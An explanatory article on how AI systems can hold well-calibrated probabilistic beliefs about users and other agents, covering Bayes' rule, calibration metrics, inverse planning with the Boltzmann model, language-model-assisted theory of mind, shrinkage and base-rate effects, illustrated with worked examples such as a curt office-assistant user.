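# How confident an AI system should be in its beliefs about another agent

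## What does it mean for a machine to be well calibrated about another agent?

AI systems that work with people or other programs form beliefs about them. An assistant guesses what a user wants from a request, a robot guesses why someone has pushed its arm, and a trading program guesses what its counterpart will accept. These systems can't observe the other party's mind, so they guess from behaviour, usually very little of it. Roboticists study this problem as learning objectives from human input. Computer scientists also call it machine theory of mind, after the psychologists' term for attributing beliefs and desires to others.

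An AI system is well calibrated about other agents when the probabilities it gives to claims about them match how often such claims turn out to be true. The AI system is the observer, and the person or program whose behaviour it interprets is the observed agent. A behavioural signal is anything the observed agent does or says that the observer treats as evidence.

Systems act on these beliefs, often without anyone checking them. An assistant with memory can store a guess about a user after one conversation and use it in every later one. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) describes chains of language-model components that use confidence to decide whether to act, ask the user or stop. An overconfident mistake in one component then passes directly to the next.

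### Angry, busy or always like this

A new user sends an AI office assistant three messages within ten minutes: "Where's the budget file", "Wrong one", and "Just the link". The assistant could conclude that she is angry, that she is busy, or that she always writes like this. It should apologise in the first case, keep its replies short for the afternoon in the second, and keep them short permanently in the third.

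Anger and busyness are states, meaning passing conditions such as a mood, a deadline or tiredness. Always writing like this would be a trait, a tendency that lasts for months or years and shows in many situations. Her intention is what she is trying to bring about by a particular action. Here her intention is fairly clear, since "Just the link" has one obvious purpose, but her mood is hard to tell. A preference is what she would choose if effort, access and price were equal. She may like long explanations but have no time to read one today, in which case an assistant that records "prefers short answers" has mistaken her lack of time for a preference.

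These beliefs need different evidence. To check her intention, the assistant can look at what she does once she has the link, or ask her. To learn her preference, it can see whether she picks a short or a long answer when she has time for either. A state shows as a change from how she normally writes, so the assistant needs earlier messages for comparison, or an outside fact such as a filing deadline at noon. For a trait, it needs messages from other days and other circumstances, because three messages sent within ten minutes are almost no evidence about her traits, even though they are good evidence about her intention.

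Psychologists formalise this distinction in latent state-trait theory, which *A Study of Latent State-Trait Theory Framework in Piecewise Growth Models* sets out. Let y be a measured behaviour, such as the curtness of a message. The "latent state" is E(y | P, S), the expected value of y for this person P in this situation S. The "latent trait" is E(y | P), the expected value for the person with the situation left open. The difference between them is the effect of the mood or the deadline. Averaging the three messages gives an estimate of E(y | P, S). Thirty more messages from the same rushed morning would make that estimate more precise but would not reduce the uncertainty about E(y | P).

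How a person expresses their personality varies a lot from moment to moment. *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations* (Bauditz, Gander and colleagues, 2026) cites intraclass correlations of .18 to .33 for momentary expressions of the Big Five personality traits (extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness). An intraclass correlation is the fraction of the total variation that lies between people, so roughly two-thirds to four-fifths of the variation is within the same person over time, including measurement noise.

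People find the task hard too. Monica Riordan and Lauren Trichtinger of Chatham University had volunteers write e-mails meant to evoke a particular emotion and send them to friends and strangers, who rated the emotions in the text and their own confidence. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *You're Joking*, participants were highly confident, especially with friends, but their confidence was unrelated to their accuracy. Riordan's interpretation was that readers can tell that a writer is angry but not how angry. The writer may not notice the problem either. The five experiments in *Egocentrism over e-mail* (2005) suggest that people overrate how well they communicate by e-mail because they "hear" the sentence as they meant it, so the user in a hurry may well think that her hurry is obvious.

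### Belief as probability

An observer that cannot settle the matter can still hold a belief in the form of a probability for each hypothesis. The prior is the probability before the evidence at hand, the posterior is the probability after the observer has counted it, and the likelihood is the probability of the observed behaviour if a given hypothesis were true. Bayes' rule connects them, and it is easiest to use in odds form:

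posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

In symbols, for two rival hypotheses H₁ and H₂ and evidence E:

$$\frac{P(H_1 \mid E)}{P(H_2 \mid E)} = \frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H_1)}{P(E \mid H_2)}$$

The likelihood ratio, the last fraction, is how many times more probable the behaviour is under one hypothesis than under the other.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one user in ten is habitually curt, so the prior odds are 1 to 9. Suppose also that habitually curt users send a curt message 80% of the time and other users 20% of the time. The likelihood ratio is then 4, and one curt message raises the odds to 4 to 9, a probability of 31%. Three curt messages would raise the odds to 64 to 9, or 88%, but only if the messages are independent given whether the user is habitually curt. If one deadline produced all three, the second and third add little evidence, and the combined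 likelihood ratio is much nearer to 4 than to 64. An assistant that was 88% sure of the user's character would then be overconfident.

The same numbers can be useless for a different question. If angry people and hurried people both write curtly 80% of the time, the likelihood ratio between anger and hurry is 1, so no number of curt messages changes the odds between them. A signal helps distinguish two hypotheses only if it is more likely under one than the other. The usual way to estimate how likely a signal is under each hypothesis is to model how agents choose among their options.

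### Calibration, accuracy and telling right from wrong

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard definition of calibration. Of 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be correct, and the same should hold at every other level:

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{stated confidence} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1}$$

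Calibration is a property of a series of judgements, not of a single one. If the assistant gives a 30% probability that a user is angry and the user turns out to be angry, that doesn't show the assistant is poorly calibrated. It would be poorly calibrated if half of all the users it gave that probability were angry.

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, illustrate this with two sellers of investments. Bob tells Alice that an investment has a 99% chance of doubling by the end of the year. She discovers that only 65% of the many others he sold at "over 95%" doubled, so she discounts what he says. Charlie makes the same claim but has no track record. Alice discounts his claim too when she learns that he has done almost no market research. An assistant that reports 90% confidence in a user's temperament after three messages is in Charlie's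 position. Even before it has a track record, one can doubt the number because it rests on so little evidence.

Calibration is different from accuracy. A system that always states 0.7 confidence and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note, but it is still wrong 30% of the time. A more accurate system can also be worse calibrated. Guo and colleagues compared a five-layer image classifier with a 110-layer one. The larger network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy, while the smaller network's confidence nearly matched its accuracy.

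Another ability is telling one's right guesses from one's wrong ones, which researchers measure with a statistic called AUROC. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains AUROC as how often you would win a bet that a randomly drawn correct judgement carries higher confidence than a randomly drawn incorrect one. A score of 0.5 is a coin flip and 1 is perfect separation. *CALIBER* (2026) reports AUROC alongside the calibration measures because an estimator can be well calibrated on average and still fail to separate its successes from its failures. An assistant that gives every user the population average has this defect.

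### Two scores

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. With N judgements, stated probabilities pᵢ, and outcomes yᵢ equal to 1 for a right guess and 0 for a wrong one:

$$BS = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower score is better. An observer that says 90% every time and is right 60% of the time scores 0.6 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.4 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.006 + 0.324 = 0.33. Nearly all of that comes from the wrong guesses. If it makes the same guesses but says 60% each time, it scores 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24.

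Expected calibration error, or ECE, is a more direct measure of the mismatch. The evaluator sorts judgements into bins by stated confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and the fraction correct in each bin, and averages the gaps with each bin weighted by its size:

$$ECE = \sum_{m}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\,\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\,\bigr|$$

Here Bₘ is the set of judgements in bin m. The observer with 90% confidence has an ECE of 0.30, and the one with 60% confidence has an ECE of zero.

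A third observer shows what ECE leaves out. It is also right 60% of the time, but it reports 80% confidence in half of its cases and 40% in the other half, and it is right at those rates.

| Observer (each right 60% of the time) | Brier score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always says 90% | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Always says 60% | 0.24 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Says 80% or 40%, correctly | 0.20 | 0 | 0.71 |

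The second and third rows have the same ECE, although only the observer in the third row can identify the users about whom it should ask a question. The Brier score differs between the two rows. It is a proper scoring rule, so an observer gets its best expected score by stating the true probabilities. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that a system can, by contrast, push its ECE towards zero by stating its overall accuracy every time. ECE also depends on how the evaluator draws the bins, and errors inside a bin can cancel out. An observer that says 80% about everyone, and is right about 95% of fluent writers and 65% of people writing in a second language, has an ECE of zero if the two groups are equally large. This is a serious problem for judgements about people, because the average doesn't show whom the observer misjudges.

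All three properties can be poor at once. *CogBattery* (2026) compared 54 language models with people on a set of cognitive tasks. On the calibration items, the models averaged .659 in accuracy and .859 in confidence, so their confidence exceeded their accuracy by .200. People averaged .722 and .793, a difference of .071. The models' AUROC was .573, close to the .5 expected from chance, while people's was .714. The averages need some care because only 21 of the 54 models were both more confident and less accurate than people, and only nine had 27 billion parameters or more. Low AUROC was more widespread, with 47 models falling below the human figure.

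Developers rarely publish calibration results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found none in the public documents for nine model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, though they offer this as an illustration rather than a complete survey. Both scores also require someone to mark each judgement right or wrong, which is harder for beliefs about people than for exam questions because nobody can see another person's intentions.

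### Two kinds of doubt

Bayes' rule divides the observer's confidence among the hypotheses on its list, and the shares always add up to 100%. The observer may be unsure which hypothesis on the list is true, and the list itself may be flawed.

The posterior expresses the ordinary kind of doubt, which is about which hypothesis is true. More observations often reduce this doubt, though not always. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives an example in which the observed agent is an AI system choosing between two treatments for a disease that also depends on blood pressure. The observer knows the results of both treatments exactly, but two different internal models of the world fit the system's behaviour and these results equally well. If the patients were also given a drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level, the system would favour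 the first treatment under one internal model and the second under the other. The preference gap is the system's estimate of how much better the expected outcome is under one option than under another. Judging from the observed behaviour, the gap in the new setting could be anywhere from −0.4 to 0.8 on a scale from −1 to 1. The observer would therefore have no grounds for confidence about which treatment the system would choose there, however long it had watched the system in the old setting.

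Doubt about the list itself is doubt about whether any of the observer's hypotheses describes the observed agent correctly. When none does, the hypotheses are misspecified. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a household robot carrying a cup. A person pushes the robot's arm down because she wants cups kept close to the table, but the robot's designers never included distance from the table among the things a person might care about. A robot using the usual methods, even one that carefully tracks its uncertainty, will take the push as evidence for one of the objectives on its list.

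This happens because the evidence enters the odds form of Bayes' rule only as a ratio of likelihoods. If the behaviour has a probability of 0.8 under one hypothesis and 0.2 under another, the ratio is 4. If the probabilities are 0.0008 and 0.0002, the ratio is still 4, so the posterior is the same even though both hypotheses explain the behaviour badly. Bobu and colleagues therefore have the robot estimate both the person's objective and how well any of its hypotheses explains what she does. When all of them explain it badly, the robot becomes less confident in its whole interpretation.

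They also concede a limit to this. If a person wants something that is missing from the list, but a listed hypothesis explains her behaviour tolerably well, the robot mistakes the misspecification for a little noise. For example, the curt user may be typing with one hand on a train, rather than being angry, busy or habitually terse. "Busy" would still fit her messages well, so nothing in them would alert the assistant that the true explanation is missing.

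Critch and Krueger think some misspecification is inevitable in any system, so perfect calibration may be impossible. They call for research on when a system's calibration is reliable and how the system could use the knowledge that it is not. One candidate tool is second-order uncertainty, in which the observer holds a set of probability distributions instead of one and can give a range, such as 30% to 80%. That would let it distinguish a 60% based on months of messages from a 60% based on three messages. According to *A formal definition and meta-model for a machine theory of mind* (2026), nobody has yet applied the technique to theory of mind. It also would not supply the missing hypothesis, since even a wide range of probabilities for "angry", "busy" and "always like this" leaves out the woman on the train.

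## How does a machine get from behaviour to a belief about an intention?

To apply Bayes' rule to a curt message, an observer needs the likelihood of that message under each hypothesis. For most behaviour, no table of these likelihoods exists, so the observer has to work them out, usually by inverse planning, which means inferring which goals would have led an agent to choose the observed actions. This reverses ordinary planning, which starts from a goal and finds actions that would reach it.

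Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, set out the method in detail, following their shorter *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (2005). They meant it as an account of how people read each other's actions, but an AI system can follow the same steps:

1. List the goals the observed agent might have, and give each a prior probability.
2. For each goal, work out how good every available action would be for an agent with that goal, counting what the action achieves and what it costs.
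3. Turn these values into probabilities, so that better actions are likelier but worse ones remain possible.
4. Find the probability of what the agent actually did under each goal. These are the likelihoods.
5. Multiply each prior by its likelihood and rescale the results so that they add up to 1. This posterior serves as the prior for the next action.

The environment matters in step 2 because it determines what else the agent could have done. Baker and colleagues showed people a circle moving through a maze towards one of three goals, A, B or C. When the circle walked around a solid wall, viewers thought A and B about equally likely. When the wall had a gap but the circle still took the same route, they thought B less likely, because an agent heading for B would have gone through the gap.

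### The noisy-choice model

Step 3 needs a rule for mistakes. If the observer assumed that agents always choose perfectly, a single detour would reduce the probability of the true goal to zero, and no later evidence could bring it back. The usual rule is the Boltzmann model, also called softmax, in which the probability of action a under goal g is proportional to the exponential of β times its utility:

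$$P(a \mid g) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, U(a,g))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\, U(a',g))}$$

U(a, g) is the net utility of action a to an agent with goal g, and the sum is over all available actions. The rationality coefficient β sets how reliably the observer assumes the agent picks its better options. At β = 0, every action is equally likely, so behaviour carries no information about goals. When β is large, the observer expects the agent to pick the best option almost every time.

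With two options, the odds of choosing the better one are exp(β × the difference in utility). If the difference is 1, a β of 2 gives odds of about 7 to 1, and a β of 10 gives odds of about 22,000 to 1. Doubling every utility has the same effect as doubling β, so a value of β from one study can't be applied directly in another that measures utility on a different scale.

The same formula appears in inverse reinforcement learning, the problem of working out from behaviour what reward an agent is pursuing. Earlier algorithms returned a single reward function. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) argues that behaviour rarely contains enough information to identify one, and gives a four-state example that at least three quite different rewards would explain. Its method returns a probability distribution over reward functions. The utility in its exponential is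 the agent's expected long-run total reward after taking the action. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) arrives at a related distribution over whole sequences of decisions.

Ramachandran and Amir describe their version of β as the observer's "degree of confidence" in the agent's ability to choose well, and for simplicity they treat it as fixed. They also assume that the agent follows the same policy throughout and isn't exploring, which lets them multiply the likelihoods of successive actions as if each were a separate piece of evidence. The three curt messages written under one deadline couldn't be treated as separate evidence in this way.

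### Tea or coffee

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Machine Theory of Mind Across Time* (Zhang, Wu and Jokinen, 2024) illustrates the problem with a woman called Janice. She takes tea on the first day, when the coffee is on a high shelf. On the second day both jars are higher, and she climbs on a stool for the tea, while the coffee is even harder to reach. On the third day both are within easy reach, and she takes coffee. She may have preferred coffee all along and chosen tea because it took less effort to get.

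The story has no numbers, so the ones here are only illustrative. The drink Janice prefers is worth 1 to her and the other is worth 0. Having to reach the coffee on the first day subtracts 1.5 from its value, and reaching the tea subtracts nothing. The observer sets β at 2 and starts with even odds on which drink she prefers.

If Janice prefers tea, the tea is worth 1 and the coffee −1.5, so she takes the tea with probability 1/(1 + e⁻⁵) = 0.993. If she prefers coffee, the tea is worth 0 and the coffee 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so she still takes the tea with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹) = 0.731. The likelihood ratio is only 1.36, so seeing her take the tea raises the probability that she prefers it from 50% to 58%.

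We now skip to the third day, when the effort is equal. A coffee lover takes coffee with probability 0.881 and a tea lover with probability 0.119, a ratio of 7.4 in favour of coffee. Dividing by the 1.36 from the first day leaves odds of 5.4 to 1, so the observer is 84% sure that she prefers coffee.

The result depends heavily on β:

| β | "Prefers tea" after she takes tea on day one | "Prefers coffee" after she takes coffee at equal effort |
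|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 58% | 54% |
| 2 | 58% | 84% |
| 10 | 50.2% | 99.995% |

Janice does the same two things in every row, but the observer's final confidence ranges from little better than a coin flip to near certainty, depending on the value of β it assumed. At β = 10, it assigns a probability of about 1 in 22,000 to her preferring tea, based on one cup of coffee that she may have chosen for a change. An observer could try to estimate β while it watches, but two choices provide almost no information about how consistent a person is.

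When the observer assumes the agent is highly rational (a high β), a choice is nearly decisive evidence unless saving effort explains it, in which case it is almost no evidence. In the bottom row, for example, the first cup of tea barely changes the probability, because a highly rational coffee lover would almost never make that climb.

The result also depends on the costs the observer assumes. Janice may be afraid of heights, or she may not mind ladders. If the observer put the cost of reaching the coffee at 0.5 instead of 1.5, with β back at 2, the first cup of tea would raise the probability of "prefers tea" to 78%. The list of alternatives matters too. Suppose that on the second day the tea costs 0.5 to reach and the coffee 2. If those are the only options, climbing for the tea has a likelihood ratio of 1.36, the same as on the first day. If Janice could also have gone without a drink,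 at no cost and no benefit, the ratio is about 3, because a coffee lover would seldom climb on a stool for tea when she could have nothing.

Zhang, Wu and Jokinen tested whether a program that works in this general way matches people's judgements. Ten participants recruited online did eight tasks of five images each. Every image showed a robot's path across a grid to a red or a blue charging station. Participants knew that the robot preferred one station but also wanted to save energy, and after each image they rated how likely it was to prefer each station. The program trained a simulated robot under many candidate preferences, measured how far each simulated path overlapped with the observed one, and built a posterior from the matches rather than from the Boltzmann formula.

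Without any tuning to the human data, the program's ratings tracked people's fairly well, with an R² of 0.78 (the share of the variation in one set of ratings that the other accounts for). The clearest difference was that the program was "more careful" than the people. This early and very small test measured agreement with people, so it can't show whether the program or the participants were better calibrated. In five of the eight tasks, the first images pointed to one station and later ones revealed a preference for the other. Caution was therefore a good policy in this experiment, but the researchers had chosen the mix of tasks, and caution might help less with a different mix.

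### People assume a beta too

The maze experiments by Baker and colleagues give some evidence that people also rely on an assumption about rationality, and that this assumption can shift. Two groups of 16 people watched almost the same movements, presented as those of an alien species. The first group judged the alien's goal as the path unfolded. The second saw a longer path and judged what the goal had been at an earlier point. In the model that best matched the judgements, β was 2.0 for the first group and 0.5 for the second, so the second group drew weaker conclusions from the movements.

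Baker and colleagues offer two possible reasons. The instructions told the second group that scientists were not sure how the aliens decide where to go, which may have made the aliens seem less predictable. Judging a past goal may also have been harder. The experiment doesn't separate the two.

The best value of β also depended on which goals the model allowed. Baker and colleagues give the example of a woman who is walking down the street, stops, turns and runs the other way. She may be behaving erratically, have changed her mind, or have finished one errand, such as posting a letter, and started the next. A model that allows only one fixed goal has to treat her turn as noise. In the first experiment, this model fitted people's judgements best with β at 0.5, compared with 2.0 for a model in which goals can change and 2.5 for one with intermediate goals. An observer that sees a lot of apparently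 irrational behaviour may therefore have failed to consider a possible explanation of the agent's goals.

Letting goals change made the model much better at predicting people's judgements. Its correlation with them was 0.97 in the first experiment and 0.95 in the second, compared with 0.82 and 0.57 for the fixed-goal model. But a crude rule, that the alien was heading for whatever it had last moved towards, reached 0.96 and 0.91, so on most trials the last step was enough to predict what people would say. Inverse planning did better mainly where the latest steps fitted two goals equally well and the earlier part of the path favoured one of them.

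### Intended effects and side effects

Many actions have several effects, and the agent may care about only one of them. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who burns down his garage to collect the insurance and also destroys Alice's car. If the observer's list of possible intentions contains "collect the insurance" and "destroy Alice's car", the fire is likely under both, and watching it more closely won't show which one Bob had.

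Ward and colleagues say that an agent intended an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for the agent had it also guaranteed that outcome. Bob intended to get the insurance money if leaving the garage alone would have been just as good for him had it also been certain to bring the money. He did not intend to destroy the car, because he would still have wanted to start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. Their full definition also covers people who act for several reasons at once, such as a donor who wants to help, to look generous and to get a tax deduction.

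An observer can test this by changing the circumstances, or waiting for them to change, and seeing whether the behaviour changes too. Ward and colleagues developed a version of the definition that relies only on behaviour and applied it to reinforcement-learning agents and language models. They prove that it agrees with the version based on the agent's own beliefs and aims if the agent is "robustly optimal", which roughly means that it keeps choosing the best action when circumstances change. If Bob is not robustly optimal, he might burn the garage down out of habit or confusion even after the insurer had paid, and the behavioural test would then give the wrong answer.

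### Using language models to fill in the steps

Inverse planning works well in mazes because someone has written down the possible goals and a computer can calculate the value of every move. Neither is true of an office or a kitchen. One alternative is to train a neural network on records of agents' behaviour to predict what they will do. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) traces this approach to a 2018 system called ToMnet. ToMnet's designers don't have to choose a β, but the network's predictions depend on how consistent the agents in its training data were, and a new agent may be more or less consistent.

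Several recent systems keep Bayes' rule and use a language model for the parts that people used to write by hand. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham, 2025) uses the language model to propose hypotheses about an agent's preferences and estimate how likely each action would be under each hypothesis. Ordinary code then calculates the posterior.

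In their first experiment, an agent chooses among a Chinese, a Mexican and a Japanese restaurant, but can't see from the start which are open. It walks past the Chinese restaurant to a room from which it can see the Japanese one, finds that closed, and goes back to eat Chinese food. The sensible inference is that it likes Japanese food best and Chinese food second. Each of the 20 hypotheses starts with a probability of 5%. The system, using GPT-4o, raised the correct one to 48.4%. When the researchers asked GPT-4o directly for the probabilities, it gave that hypothesis 1.2%, and when they asked it to reason step by step, it gave 11.9%. Two other prompting methods raised the probability that the agent preferred Chinese food, which was what it ended up eating.

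When the Japanese restaurant was open and the agent still turned back, the system gave the same hypothesis a probability of only 0.3%. It spread its belief more widely, with a total of 41.8% on three hypotheses that describe weak or inconsistent preferences.

A second experiment compared the system's probabilities with those of an exact Bayesian calculation. The correlation was 0.94 when the system used GPT-4o, while plain prompts produced no significant correlation, whichever language model was used. But the exact calculation assumed that the agent makes a random move only 1% of the time, so a system that closely matches it has the right confidence for a very rational agent and would be too confident about a more erratic one.

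Gelpí and colleagues also tried letting the language model do the final calculation. The results were no different with GPT-4o but significantly worse with two smaller models, so it seems safer to do the arithmetic in ordinary code.

Another of their cases closely resembles Janice's. Carol is planning a surprise party and tries to infer what her colleague Alice likes from four meals. Alice chooses Thai food once, but at the other three meals she eats something other than her favourites because of illness, location or what is available. The system gave 37.1% probability to the two hypotheses that matched her true preferences for Thai and Indian food, while plain prompting gave them 4.7%. Plain prompting gave 62.2% to hypotheses that she likes plain or comfort food, which attributed to taste what was due to her circumstances. This is a single invented scenario, but an assistant makes the same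 error when it records "prefers short answers" about a user who wanted them only because of a deadline.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *AutoToM*, go further by using the language model to choose what to include in the calculation. Their system starts with a minimal model of the observed agent. If the answer is too uncertain, it adds another factor, such as what the agent believes or has seen, or includes an earlier moment of the story. In one example, a florist starts arranging roses that a monkey has damaged without her knowledge. The first model left out her actions and gave a 50% probability that she thought the roses were fresh. The system then added her goal and her action, which are evidence of what she believed because she probably wouldn't make a bouquet from roses she knew were spoiled.

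Across five sets of test questions, AutoToM answered 80.9% correctly, compared with 63.4% for GPT-4o alone. People didn't have to specify the model for each kind of question, although the score rose slightly, to 82.7%, when they did. These comparisons, like those of Gelpí and colleagues, used language models from the GPT-4 generation, and the advantage over plain prompting may be smaller with newer models.

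Copying AutoToM's design for judgements about real people calls for caution. It scores each candidate model by how certain its answer is, minus a penalty for complexity, with no separate term for how well the model explains the behaviour. This works for test questions, which have definite answers in the text. When the evidence is three curt messages, the right conclusion may be that it doesn't settle the matter, and a search that rewards certainty will favour any extra assumption that appears to settle it. Zhang, Jin and colleagues also report that the language model sometimes proposes irrelevant hypotheses and misjudges likelihoods when several hypotheses are similar.

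Robots have begun to use the same approach with people. In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues, 2026), a person and a robot build a structure from coloured pieces, and each sees a target view that the other cannot. The robot asks a language model to predict what the person would do under each of four possible targets, then asks it to compare those predictions with what the person has done. The robot uses the resulting scores in place of likelihoods, so it doesn't have to solve a separate planning problem for every target.

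Five graduate students needed 5.2 steps on average when the robot kept an explicit estimate of the person's target, and 6.4 when it used the same language model without one. The robot's average belief in the correct target started at 25% and rose after each of two updates. With five participants, the difference in steps could easily be chance, and a rising average doesn't show that the probabilities were well calibrated. Mangalindan and colleagues list calibrated uncertainty estimates as future work.

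No one sets β in this robot, but its scores still imply an assumption about how reliably people act on their goals. Suppose a language model estimates that Janice would take her preferred drink 95% of the time at equal effort. On the utility scale used earlier, that gives a β of about 2.9, and seeing her take one cup of coffee multiplies the odds that she prefers coffee by 19. If the estimate is 99% instead, β is about 4.6 and the same observation multiplies the odds by 99. Someone checking the output might find either estimate reasonable, but the second makes the multiplier about five times as large.

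## How much confidence can a few observations justify?

An observer can estimate the likelihood of each message well and still be too confident, because it can overestimate how much the messages together show. It may rely too heavily on a small sample, ignore how rare an intention is, or count the same evidence several times. People make similar mistakes about each other, and psychologists have measured some of them.

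### Four curt replies out of five

Earlier examples divided users into the habitually curt and everyone else, but it is more realistic to give each user a rate, meaning the share of her messages that would be curt in the long run. Suppose that four of a user's first five messages to the office assistant are curt. The obvious guess for her rate is 0.8, but this guess isn't very secure, because a user with a true rate of 0.5 would also send at least four curt messages out of five about 19% of the time.

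The usual prior for a rate is the Beta distribution. Beta(a, b) works like an imaginary record of a curt messages and b ordinary ones, which the observer adds to the real record. After k curt messages out of n, the mean of the posterior is:

$$\frac{a+k}{a+b+n}$$

The flat prior, Beta(1, 1), treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. With this prior, the estimated mean rate for this user is 5/7, or 0.71, with a 95% interval from about 0.36 to about 0.96. The chance that she is curt less than half the time is still 11%.

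The flat prior leaves out what the company has learned from its other users. Suppose its records show that the average user is curt half the time and that Beta(10, 10) describes how users differ, which puts about 95% of users' rates of curtness between 0.29 and 0.71. With this prior, the same five messages give a mean of 14/25, or 0.56, and a 95% interval from about 0.37 to 0.74.

Pulling an estimate about one individual towards the population average when data are few is called shrinkage. The formula for the mean can be rewritten to show how strong the pull is:

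$$\text{estimate} = w \times \text{observed share} + (1-w) \times \text{population mean}, \qquad w = \frac{n}{n+a+b}$$

With five messages and a Beta(10, 10) prior, w is 5/25, so the user's own record gets a weight of 20% and the population gets 80%. The pull weakens as messages accumulate:

| Curt messages | Observed share | Estimate, flat prior | Estimate, Beta(10, 10) prior |
|---|---|---|---|
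| 4 of 5 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| 16 of 20 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| 80 of 100 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 |

The strength of the prior makes a big difference in the first row, so the observer shouldn't just pick one. A hierarchical model estimates it from data. It treats each user's rate as a draw from a common population distribution, treats each user's messages as following that user's rate, and fits both levels together. If every user had a rate of exactly 0.5, chance alone would give their five-message averages a standard deviation of about 0.22. The standard deviation would be 0.24 if the rates followed a Beta(10, 10) distribution and 0.34 if they followed a flat one. The model estimates how much users differ from how far the actual spread exceeds what chance would produce. If the excess is small, it shrinks their estimates heavily toward the population average.

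Real people may differ more than Beta(10, 10) implies. Bauditz and colleagues cite intraclass correlations of .18 to .33 for momentary expressions of personality. At those values, a person's own record would get a weight of 52% to 71% after five readings at unrelated moments. A single yes-or-no judgement of curtness is probably noisier than a personality rating, which would lower the weight, but the company would have to check this in its own records.

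Shrinkage reduces the average error across users but increases the error for unusual ones. With the Beta(10, 10) prior, the estimate for a user whose true rate is 0.9 averages only 0.58 after five messages. It takes about 100 messages for that average to reach 0.83.

The same arithmetic produces regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme results to be followed by more ordinary ones. Users in the Beta(10, 10) population who were curt in four of their first five messages will be curt in 2.8 of their next five on average, even if nothing about them has changed. An assistant that apologised to them after the first five messages would see their curtness fall by 30% on average, and could easily mistake that fall for an effect of the apology.

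People often fail to allow for how little a few observations can tell them. Tversky (1990), in *Decision Under Conflict*, describes an experiment he ran with Daniel Kahneman, using short descriptions of first-year students supposedly written by a college counsellor after an interview. One group estimated what percentage of the class had more favourable descriptions, and another predicted what percentage would get higher grades. The two groups gave essentially the same answers. The predictions should have been much closer to the average, because a paragraph based on one interview is a poor guide to a year's grades.

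People trained in statistics can still put too much confidence in small samples. In *Belief in the law of small numbers*, Tversky and Kahneman (1982; first published 1971) asked people at meetings of the Mathematical Psychology Group and the American Psychological Association to suppose that an experiment on 20 people had produced a significant result (z = 2.23). They then asked how likely it was that a further group of 10 would give a significant result on its own, by a one-tailed test. The median answer was .85. If the true effect is as large as the one observed, the expected z for the smaller group is 2.23/√2, or 1.58, which is just below the cut-off of 1.645, so the probability is a little under one half.

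Kahneman and Tversky (1972) argue in *Subjective Probability* that people judge how probable a sample is by how closely it resembles the population it came from. Sample size isn't a property of the population, so it has little or no influence on the judgement. Someone who judges this way would find four curt messages out of five as typical of a curt person as 80 out of 100.

### Rare intentions

Suppose the office assistant also watches for employees who intend to take confidential files to a competitor, and that one user in 1,000 intends to do this. The assistant treats a request to export a whole client folder as the signal. The signal's sensitivity is 90%, meaning that 90% of users with this intention make such a request, and its specificity is 95%, meaning that 95% of the other users never make one.

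Suppose 100 of 100,000 users intend to steal, and 90 of them trigger the signal. So do 5% of the other 99,900, or 4,995 users. Only 90 of the 5,085 users who trigger the signal, about 1.8%, intend to steal. An observer that takes "90% sensitivity" to mean that a user who triggers the signal is 90% likely to have this intention overestimates the probability by a factor of about 50.

The signal is still fairly good evidence. Its likelihood ratio is 0.90/0.05, or 18, so it raises the odds from 1:999 to 18:999. The resulting probability is low because the starting odds are so low. Making the signal more sensitive barely helps, since even 100% sensitivity would raise the probability only to 2.0%. Reducing false alarms helps much more. To reach 50% with this one signal, the company would have to cut them from 5% of innocent users to about 0.09%.

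Suppose a second signal, copying files to a personal drive, has the same sensitivity and specificity. If the two signals are independent given the user's intention, the odds become 324 to 999, a probability of 24%, so a user who triggers both is still about three times as likely to be innocent as not.

The second signal is useful because of this independence, which often doesn't hold. During an annual audit, honest employees might export whole folders and copy them to a personal drive so that they can work at home. If every user who triggers the first signal also triggers the second, whatever their intentions, the second adds nothing and the probability stays at 1.8%. In most real cases, the signals are partly dependent. Suppose that 45% of the innocent users who export a folder also copy it, compared with 90% of those who intend to steal it. The second signal then only doubles the odds,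 raising the probability to about 3.5%. The observer therefore needs to know how often the second signal occurs among innocent users who have already triggered the first, rather than its overall false-alarm rate.

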